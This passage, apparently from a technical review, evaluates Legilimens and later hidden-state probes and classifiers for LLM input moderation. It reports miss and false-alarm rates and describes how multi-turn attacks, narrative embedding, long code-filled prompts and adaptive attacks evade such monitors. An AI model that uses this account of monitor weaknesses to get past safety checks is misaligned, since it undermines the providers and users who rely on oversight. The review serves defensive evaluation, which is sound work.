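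Legilimens may do better on the BeaverTails goals because they resemble its training data. Against LLaMA2, PAIR succeeded on only one goal in each set even without Legilimens, so the drop to zero with Legilimens is almost no evidence of how well the classifier works.

Like the test on unseen datasets, the experiment contains no harmless prompts, so it does not measure false alarms. Wu and colleagues also do not explain what reply the attacking model received when Legilimens blocked an exchange. The attacking model can change its approach if the reply shows that a filter blocked it, but nothing prompts it to do so if it receives only the host model's answers.

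The team also tried three older attacks on text classifiers, from 2018 and 2019, which alter characters or rephrase sentences. None succeeded on any of 200 samples from OIG-Safety with any of the five host models. Two of the attacks use no information about the classifier, and the third uses only its verdicts. Legilimens on LLaMA2 misses 13.7% of the unsafe OIG-Safety messages even without an attack, so the 200 samples presumably excluded messages it already got wrong.

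### Transfer to unfamiliar attacks

Attackers keep inventing new jailbreak methods, so a provider needs to know whether a classifier trained on some methods will recognise others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token in five open-weight models. For attack methods included in training, the probes reached at least 70% accuracy on every model and over 80% on three. When the researchers left one method at a time out of training, mean accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often worse than guessing.

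This finding applies to Legilimens only indirectly. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, whereas input moderation classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and every request in the dataset was harmful. Two jailbreak methods could affect the host model in different ways and still leave the same evidence of a harmful request in its features. But Kirch and colleagues give a provider reason to test new attack methods separately rather than assume that augmentation with known ones will cover them.

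Google DeepMind's results on known jailbreaks are more encouraging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using a middle layer and every token of the prompt. Their training data contained no jailbreaks. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, but only 2.4% after the team applied a list of published jailbreaks to them. Perhaps the jailbreaks made the prompts look more suspicious.

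The same probe missed 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had embedded in a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as an external classifier, missed 20.7% of them. Attackers can still defeat such probes by adapting to them. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### A comparison of guardrails

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine guardrails, some of them in two versions, against nine jailbreak methods. They measured attack success, delay, memory use and false alarms. Legilimens is not among the nine, nor is any other classifier of hidden states. Qian and colleagues' filter appears in the survey but not in the experiments. The nearest relatives in the tests are GradSafe and GradientCuff, which use a host model's gradients. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent for these two and for GuardReasoner,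 an external guard model that reasons step by step before it judges a prompt:

| Guardrail | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 64.9 |
| GradSafe | 22.4 | 63.9 |
| GradientCuff | 14.8 | 41.1 |
| GuardReasoner, prompts only | 13.5 | 15.6 |

GuardReasoner works about equally well on both models, but the gradient methods miss many more attacks on Vicuna. Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training, since methods that use a host's internals depend on that training. Legilimens may depend on it less, because it learns from labelled examples and does not need the host to refuse. Its results still vary with the host, and it misses the most jailbreaks on Vicuna and Dolly.

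GuardReasoner and GradientCuff add the longest delays, whereas most of the other guardrails add no more than half a second. False alarms are also a problem for several methods. One version of SelfDefend, which asks a second copy of a language model to look for harmful content, flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which people might mistake for harmful ones. Legilimens would almost certainly do well on delay and memory, but how it would compare on attack success and false alarms is unknown.

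### Long conversations and harmless disguises

Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges. In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look innocent. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded 90% to 99% of the time against every guardrail that Wang, Ji and colleagues tried on Vicuna-13B. The DeepMind probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included some.

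*NeuroFilter* (2026) describes probes designed to follow a conversation, using the change in a model's internal state from turn to turn. On 450 attacks split across turns and 450 harmless conversations, they exceeded 80% accuracy after three turns on six models. The end-token state that Legilimens uses can also carry information from earlier turns if the service passes the whole conversation to the host, but Wu and colleagues did not train or test the classifier on multi-turn conversations.

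They also report no test with harmless prompts in jailbreak form, such as a request for a role-play game or a puzzle in Base64. Evidence from a similar probe suggests that these could cause many false alarms. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer's state at the last prompt token, the same position that Legilimens uses for input moderation. They replaced the harmful content of test prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers had recognised almost all the original prompts as harmful, but they passed only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. After the researchers paraphrased harmless versions from two of the datasets, the classifiers passed 83% to 100%, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors there.

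External detectors have the same problem. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the commercial and open-source products Lakera Guard and LLM Guard caught 92% and 52% of the attacks in two jailbreak formats, but also flagged 41% to 64% of the harmless prompts in those formats.

A provider could add harmless prompts in jailbreak form to the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports success with a similar remedy for probes that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. In familiar applications, training on matched harmless examples removed most of the probes' reliance on irrelevant cues, and the probes still stopped most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. False alarms also fell in new applications, but how many attacks the probes caught there depended on the model and the cut-off.

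## What later studies and deployed systems show about this kind of detector

No other team appears to have published a replication of Legilimens. The later evidence comes from similar detectors that use different host models, different training data and often different hidden states.

The nearest design is the probe that Khatri and colleagues published in September 2026. It takes the last token's hidden state from the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B and passes it to a six-layer MLP with 12.6 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the largest Legilimens classifier. On BeaverTails, 84.1% of the items that the probe flags are harmful (its precision, P), and it flags 81.4% of the harmful items (its recall, R). The F1 score that combines them is

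F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 82.7%

The table compares the probe's F1 scores with those of several guard models. AEGIS 2.0 is a set of 26,000 exchanges between people and language models, and the task there is to judge the prompt.

| Detector | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | – |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 76.8 |

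Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from two other papers, so the test items and procedures may differ from those used for their probe. They also trained their probe on each dataset's training examples, an advantage that Legilimens had over most of its baselines. A high F1 score is easy to get on BeaverTails because about 55% of its pairs are unsafe. A detector that flagged every pair would score about 71, close to Llama Guard 2's result.

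The probe does worse than Legilimens, whose error rates on BeaverTails imply an F1 of about 89 with an older host model. Wu and colleagues' test may have been easier because its labels are cleaner or because its training and test questions may overlap.

Khatri and colleagues also report an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, but they used only the dataset's plain prompts, not its jailbreaks. They did not test the probe against attacks or on a second host.

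### Probes and guard models from the same base

Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama models, and the Qwen team made Qwen3Guard from its own Qwen3 models. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, took the same base models, left them unchanged and trained a detector called SIREN on their hidden states. The table gives macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and the safe class, averaged over seven benchmarks:

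| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

This controls for differences in base model but not in training data. SIREN was trained on the training splits of all seven benchmarks, while Jiao and colleagues ran the guard models as published. Qwen3Guard still scores higher on two of the seven, ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set, at both sizes. More than half of SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard-4B comes from OpenAI's moderation set, where SIREN scores 91.2 and Qwen3Guard-4B scores 78.3.

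SIREN was also tested on Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts. This test is more persuasive because SIREN had no training examples from Think. SIREN beat the guard models on all three models' traces, by an average of 11.2 points with the 8B base model, and Llama Guard 3 1B fell to chance level.

SIREN takes its features from different places in the model than Legilimens does. It averages the vectors of all tokens in each layer, then trains a linear probe per layer with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The values with the largest weights become that layer's "safety neurons". SIREN scales each layer's neurons by how well that layer's probe did on validation data, joins them into one vector and feeds it to an MLP.

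Because the average can be computed at every point in a text, SIREN can judge an answer while a model is still writing it, whereas Legilimens waits for the end token. Annotators marked the harmful stretch in each Think trace. SIREN had caught more harmful traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model built to judge text as it is being written, by the end of that stretch and at every later point up to 256 tokens beyond it.

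In these tests SIREN was a separate guard, and its base model read text that other models had written. This requires a full pass through the base model, which a provider can avoid only if the base model is also the host. Jiao and colleagues estimate that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN because they write out a verdict of at least four tokens. This estimate is hard to follow, since a guard model that stores its computations on the text, as they assume, should need less than 1% more computation to write four tokens after reading 500.

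### One layer or many

Wu and colleagues found that features from extra blocks add little, but Jiao and colleagues found a large benefit. In the latter study, single-layer probes on Qwen3-4B peaked at an F1 of about 79 in the middle layers, did worse at the last layer, and fell 8 points short of SIREN.

The findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues only added blocks near the end of the host model, next to one they already used. Some of SIREN's 8-point gain probably also comes from its classifier. SIREN uses a nonlinear MLP, while the single-layer probes are linear, and on Legilimens, going from one classifier layer to three added 2 to 6 points by itself.

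In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic ran a cleaner test by training linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and trying them on recorded jailbreaks. The probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes with fewer layers all did worse. A provider building a Legilimens-style detector today therefore has good reason to include earlier layers.

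### Collapse on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues, whose harmless rewrites of dangerous prompts fooled last-layer probes, give the main evidence against this whole approach. Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless instructions from Alpaca:

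| Host | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe catches 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and wrongly flags 14% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A lower cut-off would catch more harmful prompts but also cause more false alarms. Using a larger host model doesn't reliably improve detection. When trained on harmful questions from a different source, the probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

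Wang and colleagues argue that the probes learn phrasing and vocabulary instead of harmfulness. To test this, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short runs of words. Most of these exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data, close to the probes' accuracy. This shows that the familiar data is easy to classify, but not that the probes use the same cues. The probes also flagged most of the harmless rewrites, which is better evidence that they rely on wording. They flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words.

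Changing the classifier or the layer did not fix the problem. Logistic regression and a small MLP also classified only about 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites as harmless, and the accuracy of probes on a middle layer fell sharply on AdvBench, much as it did for probes on the last layer. But when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the host models were right at least 96% of the time. Perhaps a model works out the answer only when asked, so the state it computes while producing an ordinary reply doesn't contain that answer in a usable form.

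Legilimens, also trained on BeaverTails, caught 79.69% of HarmBench with LLaMA2 as the host. Several differences could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues held out 6,546 prompts just for testing. Legilimens also uses a deeper classifier, and its augmentation may have taught it a wider range of harmful phrasing.

The choice of harmless training prompts may matter most. BeaverTails consists largely of questions and Alpaca of instructions, so a classifier trained on the two could learn that instructions are safe and miss HarmBench prompts, many of which are also instructions. Wu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from PIQA instead. A classifier that has seen only everyday physical tasks as safe might treat everything else as unsafe, which would raise its score on a test with no harmless prompts.

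Results with broader training data support this explanation. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) also classify the last prompt token's states. For each layer, they compute the average state of safe prompts and of harmful prompts, check which average a new prompt is closer to, and combine the results across layers. They trained on WildGuardMix, a large mixture of direct requests and jailbreaks across many kinds of harm. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached an F1 of 99.6 on HarmBench and 97.4 on XSTest. At that XSTest score, misses and false alarms together equal about 5% of the number of harmful prompts caught, which rules out false alarms on the scale that Wang and colleagues saw.

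Two earlier methods based on a model's internal representations scored 95 and 97 on HarmBench when trained on the same data, so the training data seems to matter more than how the layers are combined.

This kind of detector still performs worse on unfamiliar data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* describes probes that learn which tokens and layers to use. The best one scored an F1 of 84.5 on ToxicChat when trained on that dataset, but 72.9 when trained on WildGuardMix instead. The lower score is still slightly above the 70.8 of WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

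One could test whether Legilimens has the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe by training both teams' classifiers on both teams' data, using the same host model and equal numbers of examples. The test data would need to include HarmBench, harmless rewrites of its prompts, and XSTest. If the Legilimens classifier caught most of HarmBench and let the rewrites through, the small, narrow training sets would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it flagged the rewrites too, its 79.69% result would depend heavily on phrasing.

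### Long texts

The BeaverTails questions average 14 words, but people now give chat models whole documents and code repositories. Legilimens has to use a single vector to detect any harm in an input that long.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tests a detector that compares the last token's states in nine layers with those of 100 labelled examples. On content moderation with Qwen3.5-4B, the AUC fell from 0.777 for texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.587 for texts of over 1,000. With Gemma-4-E4B, it fell from 0.706 to 0.521, which is close to chance.

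This was partly because all the labelled examples were short. Longer examples raised the average AUC on long texts from 0.554 to 0.722. Also taking a state at every 256th token and averaging the two most suspicious scores raised it to 0.828. A classifier trained on thousands of examples may hold up better than one that finds the nearest of 100 examples, but the second improvement suggests that a single final state loses information. *Speculative Probing* (2026) likewise argues that last-token probes are not expressive enough for some tasks that a whole-sequence classifier can handle.

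Averaging over all tokens, as SIREN does, can miss a short harmful passage in a long text because the passage hardly changes the average. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for cyberattacks in prompts filled with code, and a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of them. The probe they selected, which computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, which had an average length of over 900,000 tokens. The team trained it only on short texts because training an older type of probe on long ones cost 22 times as much.

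### Probes in commercial services

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described probes built for their commercial models. Neither design appears to derive from Legilimens. Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss it as related work, and both teams trace linear probes to research from 2016.

Anthropic's system checks exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower task than general moderation. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores the exchange at every token, and a moving average smooths the scores. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

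Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge every token. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would push the probe to call that beginning harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at token t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

where z is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can pass the innocent beginning without penalty. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm gets a high weight.

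The table compares this system with three that Anthropic built without probes. The cost is relative to the oldest one. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
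| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The table clearly shows a large reduction in computation. The gain in robustness is less certain, since the last row is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and the row above it on five in 569,000. The refusal rate comes from a month-long trial that Anthropic ran on real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the larger classifier, so a service that blocked everything the probe flagged would have refused about a hundred times as many exchanges.

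When its threshold was set for standalone use, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on recorded jailbreaks but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers.

Google DeepMind's selected probe for cyberattack requests wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination that uses the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings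 informed the deployment of probes in Gemini for users, but these error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

OpenAI has since adopted the technique too. It reports in *path to astra* (September 2026) that it added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6's safeguards, alongside the model's trained refusals and other safety classifiers.

Anthropic's recent model documents describe its safeguards more broadly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, lists additional safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that its classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. This statement covers the classifiers as a group, with no separate false alarm rate for probes.
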